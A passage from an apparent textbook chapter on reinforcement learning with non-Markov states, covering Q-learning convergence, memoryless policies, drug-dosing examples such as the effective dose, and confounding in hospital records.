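Observed rewards are not always the safer choice, however. *Commit to the Bit* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2026) analyses a corridor of $k$ cells that all look the same. Entering the corridor and each further step along it give a reward of $-1$, and the exit at the far end gives $k$, so the total reward for walking through is 0. A program that always walks right passes through cells with true values 1, 2, 3, up to $k$. With ten cells, the average of the observed returns is 5.5. But the program always enters at the first cell, so to decide whether to go in it needs that cell's value, which is 1. The one-step Bellman equation gives exactly this value. If another exit at the start gave a reward of 1, a program relying on the average would wrongly prefer the corridor.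 So when the two estimates disagree, we can tell that something is missing from the state, but not which estimate to trust.

### Learning while acting

So far the doctors' behaviour has stayed fixed. Many programs collect their own data while they learn, usually with an *epsilon-greedy* rule, which takes the action with the higher Q-value most of the time and occasionally tries another one. In treat-or-wait, a program that follows this rule never settles on a policy.

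Suppose the program takes the action with the higher Q-value 95% of the time. While treating has the higher value, 95% of treatments follow another treatment, so the average reward of a treatment is $1 - 3 \times 0.95 = -1.85$. The Q-value of treating falls until waiting looks better. The program then treats 5% of the time, nearly always after a wait, and the average reward of a treatment rises to 0.85. The Q-value of treating climbs until treating looks better again.

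With a fixed step size, the Q-values and the policy both keep changing. If the step size shrinks over time, the Q-values settle at 0 for both actions, but the preferred action keeps changing. The value of waiting is 0.9 times the value of the next state, so if both actions have the same value v, then v = 0.9v, and v must be 0. The survey *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this combination of converging parameters and an oscillating policy *chattering*. According to the survey, nothing guarantees that the policies in such a cycle are good, and there is often no way to check how they compare with the best policy.

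This also happens in experiments. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) describes Q-learning on a small problem in which pairs of different states shared Q-values. With 5% epsilon-greedy exploration, both the policy and the values oscillated. Q-learning first moved towards the better policy, then suddenly moved away from it as its value estimates improved. Two actor-critic methods, which adjust action probabilities gradually instead of switching outright, converged on a randomized policy under which all states had about equal value estimates.

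Gradual adjustment would stop the flipping in treat-or-wait too, but the treatment probability it settles on depends on the estimates it uses. If the program raises the probability of whichever action looks better, it settles where the two look equally good. With one-step estimates, that happens at $p = 1/3$, where the average reward is 0, no better than never treating. With observed rewards, it happens at about $p = 0.175$, where the average reward is 0.083 an hour, almost exactly the most that any fixed treatment probability can earn.

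### The process that Q-learning solves

Treat-or-wait is a special case of a general result about Q-learning under a fixed behaviour policy. Let $\bar r(s,a)$ be the average reward that follows action $a$ in state $s$ over a very long record, and let $\bar P(s' \mid s,a)$ be the proportion of those cases in which the next state is $s'$. As Chandak, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments*, prove, Q-learning converges to the only solution of

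$$q(s,a) = \bar r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} q(s',a').$$

This is the Bellman equation of an ordinary Markov decision process. That process may not exist in the world, but its rewards and transitions are well defined, and Q-learning solves it correctly. In treat-or-wait, the process has one state, and treating gives an average reward of $1-3p$ regardless of what happened the hour before.

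The proof splits each update into three parts: the average update if the state were Markov, ordinary random noise, and the difference between the prediction from the full history and the prediction from the state alone. In treat-or-wait, that difference is $3p$ for a treatment after a wait and $3p - 3$ for a treatment after a treatment. The first case makes up a fraction $1-p$ of the treatments and the second a fraction $p$, so the differences cancel out over time. They still cause temporary errors in the estimates, and Chandak and colleagues found no good general bound on their size.

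The theorem has several conditions:

- there are finitely many states and actions;
- the behaviour policy stays fixed, and every action keeps occurring in every state;
- the process is *ergodic*, which means that averages over one long run approach fixed limits that don't depend on how the run began;
- the step sizes shrink, but slowly enough that the program never stops learning;
- the next observation depends on the distant past in a suitably smooth way.

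Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, make weaker assumptions. When the step size is one over the number of visits to a state-action pair, they require only that the averages $\bar r$ and $\bar P$ converge along the recorded run. The process doesn't have to be stationary from the start, and the hidden variables can take infinitely many values. But these averages may not exist if the doctors in the record gradually change their habits.

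Why should the answer depend on the behaviour policy? A state that isn't Markov lumps together situations with different futures, and the behaviour policy determines how common each of them is in the data. In a Markov state every history has the same future, so the proportions don't matter. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, measured the effect in a process with six hidden states, two observations and two actions. They ran Q-learning, with the latest observation as the state, on data from three behaviour policies:

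| Probability of action 0 after observation 0 / observation 1 | Value of the learned policy |
|---|---|
| 20% / 80% | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 1.064 |
| 80% / 20% | 2.633 |

The last of these is the best any policy can do if it always takes the same action after a given observation. With the same process and algorithm, the other two data sets produced policies worth less than half as much.

Sinha and colleagues credit a 1994 paper by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan with the first convergence proof, for a program that takes the latest observation as its state but ignores it and chooses actions at random. In 2002 Perkins and Pendrith showed which Q-values further learning would leave unchanged, but not that Q-learning would reach them. Later work proved that it does when the behaviour policy is fixed. That proof does not cover the epsilon-greedy rule, because the rule changes the behaviour whenever the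 preferred action changes.

An algorithm can also converge to a poor policy. *Adaptive Agent Design* (2026) proves that soft Q-learning, a variant of Q-learning that randomizes its actions, converges, but notes that this doesn't guarantee a near-optimal policy. Such a guarantee would require structure that non-Markov processes don't have in general.

### When the table is too large

These theorems assume that Q-values are stored in a table with a separate entry for each state and action. With many measurements, the table becomes too large to use, and a program has to compute Q-values from a formula with adjustable weights. The simplest formula is linear, which means it is a weighted sum of features such as temperature and heart rate. Kara (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes*, studies this method when the state isn't Markov.

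Temporal-difference learning still converges when evaluating a fixed policy, provided the process's dependence on its past fades quickly enough and the features are not redundant. It reaches the same weights as it would on an auxiliary Markov decision process built from the real process's long-run averages. The learned values contain one error from replacing the real process with the auxiliary one and another from approximating the values with a linear function.

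Q-learning, which looks for the best policy, has no such guarantee, even when the state is Markov. The Bellman update shrinks the largest error in the table, as the previous chapter explained, but fitting a linear formula minimizes the *average* squared error over the data and can increase the largest error. The two steps together may therefore not converge. Kara lists three exceptions: the auxiliary process fits the linear formula exactly, the behaviour policy covers the features well enough compared with the policies that Q-learning might learn, or the features divide the measurements into a grid of boxes, which makes the method a table again. Neural networks are more complicated than any of these, so the convergence theorems for tables shouldn't be taken as assurance about them.

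### Why improving a policy can make it worse

Many learning methods alternate between estimating the Q-values of the current policy and switching to the actions with the highest Q-values. With a Markov state, each switch leaves the policy at least as good as before. Taking the highest-valued action once and then returning to the old policy is at least as good as following the old policy throughout. Taking the highest-valued action at the next step too is at least as good again, because the Q-values still compare the actions correctly. Extending this to every later step gives the new policy.

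This argument fails in treat-or-wait even if the Q-values come from observed rewards and contain no estimation error. When the doctors treat 20% of the time, their policy is worth 0.8. Waiting once and then returning to that policy is worth 0.83, compared with 0.69 for treating once, so the improvement step selects always waiting, which is worth 0. The one-step estimates lead to constant treatment, which is even worse.

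Splitting the comparison by the previous action shows where the argument fails. After a wait, treating is better than waiting by 0.46. After a treatment, it is worse by 2.54. Under the doctors' policy 80% of hours follow a wait and 20% follow a treatment, so the average is

$$0.8 \times 0.46 - 0.2 \times 2.54 = -0.14.$$

Once the program stops treating, every hour follows a wait, which is when a treatment would have been worthwhile. The comparison was correct for a single change to the doctors' policy, but not for making the same change in every hour. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the same problem for programs that estimate transition probabilities between observations and then plan with them, because the new policy changes those probabilities. If the program instead uses the two comparisons separately, it learns in a single improvement step to treat after a wait and wait after a treatment,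 which is the best policy.

In some cases no value for an observation would lead to the right decisions. Eberhard and colleagues give an example with two hidden states that look the same and that the program can enter. From one place the program should enter, which it will do only if the shared observation has a value above 0, but from another it should stay away, which requires a value below 0. Better estimation can't resolve this, because the program needs two different values and the observation can have only one.

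### What a policy without memory can achieve

In treat-or-wait, a program that can't remember its last action and treats with probability $p$ earns $p(1-3p)$ an hour in the long run. The best choice, $p = 1/6$, earns $1/12$, or about 0.083. Alternating between treating and waiting earns $1/2$, six times as much. With discounting and a start after a wait, the best fixed probability rises slightly to about 18.5%, and its value is 0.93, compared with 5.26 for alternating. More data or computing can't close this gap unless the program is also given more information when it chooses an action.

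The best policy here is randomized, although randomizing is never necessary in a Markov decision process, as the previous chapter explained. A program without memory that always takes the same action after the same observation can only treat every hour, which earns −2 an hour in the long run, or never treat, which earns 0. Randomizing lets a program without memory treat occasionally, usually after a wait.

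Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, therefore included randomized policies in the search. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give another example with a single unchanging observation, where the best fixed policy takes one of two actions about 39% of the time. In an office example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot looking for a printer can end up in either of two identical-looking stretches of hall, and must go east in one and west in the other. If it always goes the same way, it can get stuck forever, so its average time to reach the printer is infinite. If it goes east with probability about 0.6, it eventually gets out.

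Randomizing only helps in the right proportion, though. Q-learning can produce a randomized policy through *entropy regularization*, which adds a bonus for keeping the choice of action unpredictable. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, prove that this version also converges, to the solution of a regularized auxiliary process that again depends on the behaviour policy. In treat-or-wait with $p = 0.2$, the Q-value of treating is still 0.4 higher than that of waiting. A standard amount of regularization, with probabilities proportional to $e^{q}$, gives a policy that treats 60% of the time and loses 0.48 an hour. A stronger bonus would bring the probability of treating closer to 50%, but never down to the 17% that works best, because the action with the higher Q-value is always chosen more than half the time.

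A program that chooses actions by the hour can do better than one that chooses at random. If the program is told that the first hour follows a wait, it can earn the full 5.26 by treating in odd hours and waiting in even ones, using no other information.

The 2024 paper on periodic Q-learning tests this idea on a row of numbered cells with only two different observations. In each cell, one action gives a reward of 1 and moves the program forward, while the other gives a reward of -1 and sends it back to the beginning. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy with full memory has a discounted return of 10, and the best one that always takes the same action after the same observation has a return of 4.02. Letting the policy repeat in a cycle of three steps raises this to 7.48, and a cycle of nine steps raises it to 9.61. Longer cycles aren't always better, since a cycle of four steps gives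 only 6.18.

The program still needs suitable data to learn such a policy. If the doctors in treat-or-wait treat at the same rate in every hour, adding the clock to the state changes nothing, because the average reward of a treatment is $1-3p$ in both odd and even hours. If they instead treat 80% of the time in odd hours and 20% in even hours, a treatment earns 0.4 on average in odd hours and −1.4 in even hours. Q-learning then finds the alternating policy.

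### Why the best memoryless policy is hard to find

In treat-or-wait, one line of algebra gives the best probability, but the problem becomes hard when there are many observations. Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is *NP-hard*, which means that a method that always solved it in a reasonable time could also solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody knows such a method. Kaelbling and colleagues report that finding the best randomized memoryless policy is also NP-hard, and that even the best deterministic one can perform very badly.

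In a Markov decision process, the Bellman equation lets a program choose the best action in each state separately. When observations hide part of the state, the action chosen after one observation affects which hidden states lie behind the others, and so which actions are best there. Improving the policy one observation at a time can therefore stop at a local optimum, a policy that only a combination of changes would improve. Some methods find such local optima, including for randomized policies, but they can't guarantee the best policy overall.

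*Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) distinguishes between training in a simulator, where the program has access to the hidden state, and training from observations alone. In a simulator, the program can measure how often each observation comes from each hidden state. When it has only observations, as in hospital records, it can directly estimate only the average Q-value of each action after each observation.

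Littman's result concerns the hardest cases, and some useful classes of problem are easier. Eberhard and colleagues identify one such class, which they call *rewire-robust* processes. Rewiring a process changes which of the possible hidden states the program lands in when it first encounters an observation, and leaves the rest of the process alone. A process is rewire-robust if a policy that is best after any such change is also best in the original process. Eberhard and colleagues prove that a slightly modified version of Q-learning can find the best memoryless policy for these processes, provided every run eventually ends. In the modified version, the program chooses an action when it encounters an observation and repeats it until the observation changes.

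In the corridor, sticking to an action helps because a program that keeps changing direction rarely reaches the far exit, so its records contain many penalties for stepping right and very few rewards. If it instead commits to going right, it walks the entire corridor and records the total reward from that policy. In the paper's experiments, repeated with 1,000 random seeds, ordinary Q-learning made no progress even in very short corridors, while the committed version quickly found the best policy.

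The same idea works in treat-or-wait if we replace discounting with a 10% chance that the run ends after each hour, and start every run after a wait. A program that commits to treating then treats for ten hours on average, and only the first dose earns +1. The average reward of a treatment is −1.7, so the program learns not to treat. The program can also be allowed to commit to randomized rules. If one of these is to treat with probability $1/6$, it earns an average of 0.09 an hour, more than the other options. Commitment still can't produce the alternating policy, because the program would need to know its last action or the time.

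### When a violation does little harm

Most violations of the Markov assumption are milder than the one in the treat-or-wait example. Kaelbling and colleagues write that Q-learning handles small violations well, though it can oscillate in simple environments. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that memoryless policies can do fairly well in many partially observable problems. Q-learning often performs poorly on these problems, whereas SARSA($\lambda$), which combines one-step estimates with longer stretches of observed rewards, often does very well. This fits treat-or-wait, where the observed rewards included a delayed penalty that the one-step estimates missed.

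Q-learning still converges to the best policy when the Markov assumption is violated if the histories that share a state also share their optimal Q-values, a case from the previous chapter. Eberhard and colleagues note this result, citing earlier work by Majeed and Hutter. In *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, Majeed (2021) builds on it to show that programs with suitable summaries of the history can act optimally in a very large class of non-Markov problems.

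For small violations, Chandak and colleagues prove a bound. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that knowing the full history never changes the probability of any event concerning the next observation by more than $\varepsilon$. Then the learned Q-values differ from the optimal ones over full histories by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the error is at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 100 on a scale from 0 to 100, so it doesn't rule out any error. The condition is also strict, because it has to hold after every history, including very unlikely ones. Kara and Yüksel consider this too restrictive for hidden-state processes, where old observations often lose their influence on average but not in every case. The bound is therefore most useful when it is small, and a large bound doesn't mean that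 the learned policy is bad.

A milder version of treat-or-wait is a better guide to what to expect. Suppose a treatment after a wait still earns 1, but a treatment after another treatment earns $1-c$. If $c$ is 0.1 instead of the original 3, a treatment earns $1-0.1p$ on average, which is positive for every $p$. Q-learning then recommends constant treatment however often the doctors treated, the epsilon-greedy rule converges, and constant treatment is the best policy. If the doctors treat 20% of the time, the predicted value is 9.8 and the true value after a wait is 9.1.

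Constant treatment remains the best policy until $c$ reaches about 0.53. Above that, alternating is better, but the average reward of a treatment stays positive for every $p$ as long as $c$ is below 1. At $c = 0.7$, for example, Q-learning recommends constant treatment from any set of records, which is worth 3.7 after a wait, compared with 5.26 for alternating. The recommendation is the same for every behaviour policy and never oscillates, so the 30% loss occurs without either warning sign from the original example.

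## Why does a patient's response depend on more than the latest measurements and dose?

Treat-or-wait is an invented problem, but in many real treatments, too, the effect of a dose depends on what the patient received earlier. The way doctors work is weaker evidence for such long dependence than it seems, though people often cite it.

### Doctors' decisions and patients' responses

The order of dependence is a property of the patient's response. A good doctor looks at trends, past treatments and old test results before choosing a dose, but this habit is part of the behaviour policy. Ye and colleagues give it as an example of longer dependence and then refer to "higher-order Markov processes", although their own formal definition concerns only the next state, and a separate condition allows the policy to use information from several earlier steps.

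A doctor's use of a patient's history doesn't show whether the patient's response depends on it. Suppose a doctor searches twenty years of notes for a penicillin allergy before prescribing an antibiotic. If the recorded state already includes any such allergy, the old notes add nothing to a prediction of how the patient will respond. Conversely, a pump that delivers the same dose of insulin every hour doesn't use the history, but the patient's blood glucose still depends on the earlier doses.

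The fact that doctors read charts is still some evidence that a patient's history matters, since they would have little reason to read them if the latest measurements were always enough. But a doctor may also read a chart because a protocol requires it, or to find something that the data set's state already includes. Settling the question requires comparing patients who have the same state and dose but different histories, which a later chapter covers.

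In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) give three separate reasons for including part of a patient's history in the state. It may have influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome, in which case leaving it out biases the estimates (the next chapter covers this). It may change how well a treatment works. It may also be needed for the state to satisfy the Markov assumption.

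### Old doses that keep acting

A treatment can have a lasting effect without breaking the first-order assumption. If yesterday's fluids matter only because they raised today's blood pressure, and blood pressure is in the state, the fluids need no separate entry. Lu and colleagues explain that leaving out past treatments means assuming that those treatments affect the future only through the measurements in the state. They think this assumption is usually false. Their example is vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels and can cause long-term heart and circulation problems that don't show up in short-term measurements.

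Some drugs act with a delay. Warfarin prevents blood clots by interfering with the liver's production of four clotting factors, but it doesn't remove the factors already in the blood. According to Bristol-Myers Squibb's Coumadin label, warfarin's effect generally begins within 24 hours but may not peak until 72 to 96 hours after a dose. Unbound Medicine lists warfarin's half-life as 42 hours, so 70% to 80% of a dose has gone by the time its effect peaks. A single dose acts for two to five days, so the effects of daily doses overlap. A state that contains only today's clotting test and today's dose therefore omits several earlier doses that still affect clotting.

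Slow production of clotting factors is only one source of delay. *Implementation of pharmacokinetic and pharmacodynamic strategies in early research phases*, a paper on drug development at Novartis, also lists the time a drug takes to reach its target, slow activation of receptors, and active substances that the body makes from the drug.

An insulin injection keeps lowering blood glucose for about four hours. If two people both have a reading of 180 mg/dL but only one injected five units an hour ago, another five units might be dangerous for that person, while the same dose might be right for the other. The order of the dependence, meaning the number of past steps that matter, depends on the time step as well as the drug, because four hours covers four hourly doses or 48 five-minute ones.

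With the cancer drug doxorubicin, past doses affect the risk of later ones for the rest of a patient's life. The prescribing information for Pfizer's *doxorubicin hydrochloride* warns that the risk of damage to the heart muscle is generally proportional to cumulative exposure, that the damage can appear years after treatment ends, and that earlier doses of related drugs count too. Another US label, *Doxorubicin Hydrochloride for Injection, USP*, puts the probability of impaired heart function at 1–2% after a total of 300 mg per square metre of body surface, 3–5% after 400, and 6–20% after 500. Another 100 mg per square metre therefore adds far more risk for a patient who has already had 400 than for one who has had 300, even if their hearts look equally healthy today. Leaving out any part of the treatment history could understate the risk, but the lifetime total captures most of the relevant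 information.

The current amount of drug in the blood can be almost useless for predicting this kind of harm. In a trial of fexinidazole against chronic Chagas disease, patients' white blood cell counts fell and their liver enzymes rose after almost all of the drug had left their bodies. *Pharmacokinetic-Pharmacodynamic Assessment of the Hepatic and Bone Marrow Toxicities* therefore used a measure of total exposure instead of the current concentration.

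Earlier doses can also weaken later ones. After weeks of daily morphine, a dose that once relieved a patient's pain may no longer be enough. *Kinetics of drug action in disease states* attributes this tolerance to feedback mechanisms by which the body counteracts a drug. The same mechanisms can cause a rebound when treatment stops, because the body keeps counteracting a drug that is no longer there. Two patients with the same pain score can therefore need very different doses if their past doses differ.

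### Physiology that nobody measures

History can matter even if a patient has never received a drug, because the latest measurements show only part of the patient's condition. A glucose reading doesn't show whether the patient has just eaten, or how much glucose the liver is releasing during a fast. Comparing it with an earlier reading helps with both by showing whether glucose is rising or falling.

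The sensor adds another delay. In the simulator described in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the sensor measures a smoothed version of blood glucose that lags behind the real level. The reading also has random noise and a scale error that drifts slowly between 0.9 and 1.1, so a true value of 100 could appear as anything from 90 to 110 before noise is added. Noise that is independent from step to step may do little harm, as Mysore's results suggested, but a slow drift is a hidden state that older readings can help to estimate.

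In intensive care, the hidden part of a patient's state can be what the doctor is treating, such as pain that a heavily sedated patient can't report. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) therefore models pain management as a hidden-state process, and its policy chooses the doses of several drugs from a summary of the history.

### Irregular timing and coarse time bins

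Researchers can also create dependence on the past when they prepare the data. Nurses take measurements at irregular times, and most studies average them into bins of equal length. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, found such resampled data in 43 of the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed.

Suppose half of a drug disappears every hour. Four units given at the start of a four-hour bin leave 0.25 units at the end, while four units given just before the end leave almost four. The binned record is the same in both cases. Earlier bins may help distinguish them, for example if the patient gets the drug on a regular schedule. When they do, the binned process has a higher order.

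Binning can even reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. Suppose a patient's glucose is high at 9:10 and a doctor raises the insulin rate at 9:24. With hourly bins, a common precaution is to pair each action with the average measurement from the hour *before*, so that the state never includes anything the action might have caused. The 9:10 reading then becomes part of the observation that follows the action, so insulin appears to rise before glucose. In the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions, Frost and colleagues identified 39,342 cases of high glucose followed by an insulin increase, with a median gap of 14 minutes, and 2,049 cases of low glucose followed by a reduction, with a median gap of 8 minutes. Binning reversed the apparent order in more than 70% of these pairs, and wider bins reversed more.

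To test how grouping data into four-hour bins affects learning, researchers trained three learning algorithms on data from 30 simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, whose insulin changed at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. Every algorithm trained on the binned data did worse than the simulated clinician that had generated the data, and up to 60% worse than the same algorithm trained on the original timings. But a standard evaluation on the binned data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times higher than the policies achieved.

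All three algorithms used a recurrent network, which can remember earlier inputs, but remembering binned data doesn't restore what the averaging removed. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the Markov violation, though, because binning also misrepresented how often the programs could act. The intervals were also random, whereas real doctors check on sicker patients sooner, so the loss in a hospital could be larger or smaller.

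Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original timings and using a *semi-Markov* model, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of both the next state and the time until the next decision. The Bellman equation then discounts the next state's value by $\gamma^{\Delta t}$, where $\Delta t$ is the elapsed time.

### The effective dose

If the only missing piece is the drug left over from earlier doses, a single additional number can be enough. Basu, Legault and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing*, get there with two assumptions:

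- **Exponential decay:** at every step, the remaining effect of a dose shrinks by the same factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1.
- **Additive effects:** the effects of separate doses add up, and no dose changes the effect of another.

Let the *effective dose* $e_t$ be the total that earlier doses still contribute at step $t$, before the new dose $a_t$. The previous dose counts in full, the one before it has shrunk once, and so on:

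$$
\begin{aligned}
e_t &= a_{t-1} + \lambda a_{t-2} + \lambda^2 a_{t-3} + \ldots\\
&= a_{t-1} + \lambda\,(a_{t-2} + \lambda a_{t-3} + \ldots)\\
&= a_{t-1} + \lambda e_{t-1}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The bracket in the second line is just the effective dose one step earlier. The program starts with $e_0 = 0$ and updates one number at each step, without storing any old doses. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and doses of 4, 0, 2 and 0 units, the calculation goes as follows:

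| Step | Effective dose | New dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 × 4 + 0 = 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 × 2 + 2 = 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 × 3 + 0 = 1.5 | |

A patient whose only dose was 3 units at step 2 would also have an effective dose of 3 at step 3. Under the two assumptions, these patients have the same amount of drug left now and at every later step, so the differences in their earlier doses no longer matter. The state $(o_t, e_t)$ is then first-order, meaning that the next effective dose depends only on $e_t$ and $a_t$, and the next glucose reading depends only on the current reading, $e_t$ and $a_t$.

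The formula also covers two earlier cases. With $\lambda = 0$, the effective dose is the previous dose, which the state had to include in treat-or-wait. With $\lambda = 1$, nothing decays and the effective dose is the lifetime total, as for doxorubicin.

### A sliding block and a simulated patient

Basu and colleagues first tested the idea on a task where a program pushes a block across a slippery floor to a target, using as little force as possible. The program receives the block's position but not its velocity. They compared ordinary Q-learning with the same algorithm using position and "effective push" as its state. The version with the effective push consistently earned more reward across ten random seeds.

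They designed this test so that the lasting effect of a push was the only violation of the Markov assumption. Exponential decay is probably only an approximation here, though, because ordinary sliding friction slows an object at a constant rate, not by a constant proportion. Two successive positions would also have revealed the velocity, as with the ball on the track, but the comparison didn't include a program that used them.

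The second test used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved. The program chose insulin doses of 0 to 5 units for one virtual adult. Each step with glucose between 100 and 150 mg/dL earned 10 points, larger doses cost slightly more, and a run ended with a penalty of 100 if glucose fell below 70 or rose above 200. Basu and colleagues compared four policies:

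- a fixed rule that gives more insulin at higher glucose levels;
- DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network, using only the latest glucose reading;
- ADRQN, which adds a recurrent network that reads the last 15 steps of the dosing history;
- Effective-DQN, which uses the latest reading and the effective dose.

The fixed rule earned the least and DQN did only slightly better. ADRQN and Effective-DQN earned far more, and about as much as each other. Test runs from ten starting levels, reported in the paper's appendix, show how the policies differ:

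| Policy | Runs ending below 70 | Runs ending above 200 | Training time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 10 | 0 | not reported | not reported |
| ADRQN | 4 | 6 | 360 minutes | 1,623 MiB |
| Effective-DQN | 0 | 10 | 129 minutes | 1,513 MiB |

DQN learned to give one unit of insulin at every step, much like the constant treatment in treat-or-wait. Without information about how much insulin was still active, it kept adding more until glucose fell too low. Effective-DQN also gave only one unit at a time, but it learned when to skip a dose.

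Every run of Effective-DQN ended with high glucose, and none ended with low glucose, which is more dangerous. The high-glucose endings are less alarming because Basu and colleagues had lowered the simulator's upper limit from 350 to 200 to make the task smaller. Still, the state didn't include the simulated patient's meals, which can't be inferred from a record of past insulin. The table covers one trained program of each kind and one virtual patient, without sensor noise.

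Effective-DQN trained almost three times as fast as ADRQN but used only 7% less memory. Basu and colleagues report that ADRQN's computing time grew exponentially with the length of the history. This is surprising because a recurrent network normally does about the same amount of work for each additional step. The implementation may be partly responsible.

Wang and Gu (2024), in *An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the effective dose on the same virtual patient but replaced the one-step update with one that adds up 16 steps of observed rewards. They also replayed the most informative transitions more often. Together, these changes kept glucose in the target range for 85.6% of the test time, a share 28.7% higher than with Effective-DQN. The gain could come from faster learning, or from the longer reward sequences compensating for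 information still missing from the state. Almost all runs still ended when a meal pushed glucose too high.

### Where one running number is not enough

The first difficulty is choosing the decay factor $\lambda$. Basu and colleagues set it to 0.99 and Wang and Gu set it to 0.95, for the same virtual patient. Half of a dose disappears after 69 steps with 0.99 and after 14 with 0.95. At a constant one unit per step, the effective dose levels off at $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is 100 units with 0.99 and 20 with 0.95. A neural network can correct for the difference in scale, but not for giving old doses the wrong weight relative to new ones.

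Real patients also differ. According to Unbound Medicine, some have a genetic variant that makes them break down warfarin more slowly. If a program treats many patients and doesn't know each one's decay factor, that factor is a hidden state, and the patient's response to earlier doses is evidence about it. The history then matters even if the decay is exponential. Basu and colleagues avoided this problem by training on a single patient.

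More recent insulin studies use the same idea under the name *insulin on board*, but the shape of the decay differs between them. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) subtracts a quarter of the original dose every hour, so none remains after four. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) uses a curve from Loop, an open-source insulin controller, in which a dose acts weakly at first, peaks at 55 minutes and ends at 240. The percentages in the second row below come from the area under that curve. The third row is an exponential decay chosen to match the second row at one hour.

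| Share of a dose still to act after | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Loop's curve | 64% | 24% | 4% | 0% |
| Exponential | 64% | 41% | 27% | 17% |

The shape of the decay matters because a single running total is enough only if the decay is exponential. Under the straight-line rule, a person who has just injected one unit has one unit on board, and so does a person who injected four units three hours ago. In the next hour, a quarter of a unit will act in the first person and a whole unit in the second. The total is the same for both, so the time of each dose still matters. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* also omits the steady background supply from its insulin-on-board figure, which covers only one-off doses, so the figure understates the active insulin after a recent increase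 in the background rate.

Delay causes a similar problem, because the effective dose is largest straight after a dose, when a slow drug has hardly begun to work. For warfarin, including a clotting test in the state partly solves this by showing how far the effect has progressed. But the four clotting factors run down at different speeds, and one test result can't show the level of each. The delay can also change as a disease progresses or as doses accumulate. The review *Are plasma drug concentrations still necessary?* describes a lag between the blood level of levodopa, a drug for Parkinson's disease, and its greatest benefit for movement, and recommends against treating such lags as constants.

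Another assumption is that doses simply add up. *Dynamical Synergy of Drug Combinations during Cancer Chemotherapy* found that in data on colorectal cancer, the effect of treatment grew roughly with the square of the cumulative dose, so the second of two equal doses would add three times as much as the first. The method can still work in this case, because a program can learn a curved response to a running total, but it fails when patients with the same total respond differently.

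One drug can change how quickly the body clears another. The antifungal drug fluconazole blocks the enzyme that breaks down most of a patient's warfarin, so warfarin's decay factor depends on how much fluconazole is present. Basu and colleagues explicitly exclude drug combinations. Tolerance is a problem even with one drug. Earlier doses of morphine leave some drug in the body, which relieves pain, but they also cause an adaptation that weakens the effect of the next dose. The drug may be gone within a day while the adaptation lasts for weeks, so the state would need at least one more running total of past doses, with a slower decay.

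## What happens to treatment policies learned from hospital records when the state leaves out history?

The doctors in treat-or-wait chose at random, but real doctors read the patient's chart first. Suppose an earlier dose influences both a doctor's next choice and the patient's outcome, and the state leaves that dose out. The dose is then a *confounder*. Patients who get the next treatment and patients who don't also tend to differ in whether they had the earlier dose, so comparing their outcomes gives a wrong estimate of the treatment's effect. This bias arises even with a single decision, and more records don't remove it.

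### A confounder in 2,000 patients

In a hypothetical group of 2,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, everyone has the same measurements this hour. Half have had little fluid through a drip so far, and half have had a lot. Doctors must decide whether to give each patient another litre. Because too much fluid can collect in the lungs, they mostly give it to the patients who have had little.

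| Earlier fluid | Another litre | Patients | Survivors | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| little | given | 800 | 720 | 90% |
| little | withheld | 200 | 170 | 85% |
| a lot | given | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| a lot | withheld | 800 | 480 | 60% |
| **all patients** | given | 1,000 | 820 | 82% |
| **all patients** | withheld | 1,000 | 650 | 65% |

An analyst who leaves earlier fluid out of the state has only the bottom two rows. In those rows, survival is 17 percentage points higher with the extra litre, so the learned policy is to give it to everyone, with a predicted survival of 82%. Actual survival under that policy is 70%, which is lower than both the 73.5% under the doctors' own decisions and the 72.5% from never giving the litre. The best policy gives the litre only to patients who have had little fluid, and its survival is 75%, but a program can't learn that policy from a state that omits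 earlier fluid.

The prediction goes wrong because it uses the wrong mix of patients. With $h$ for the amount of earlier fluid,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{in the records:}\quad & \sum_h \Pr(h \mid \text{give})\,\Pr(\text{survive} \mid h, \text{give}) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82,\\
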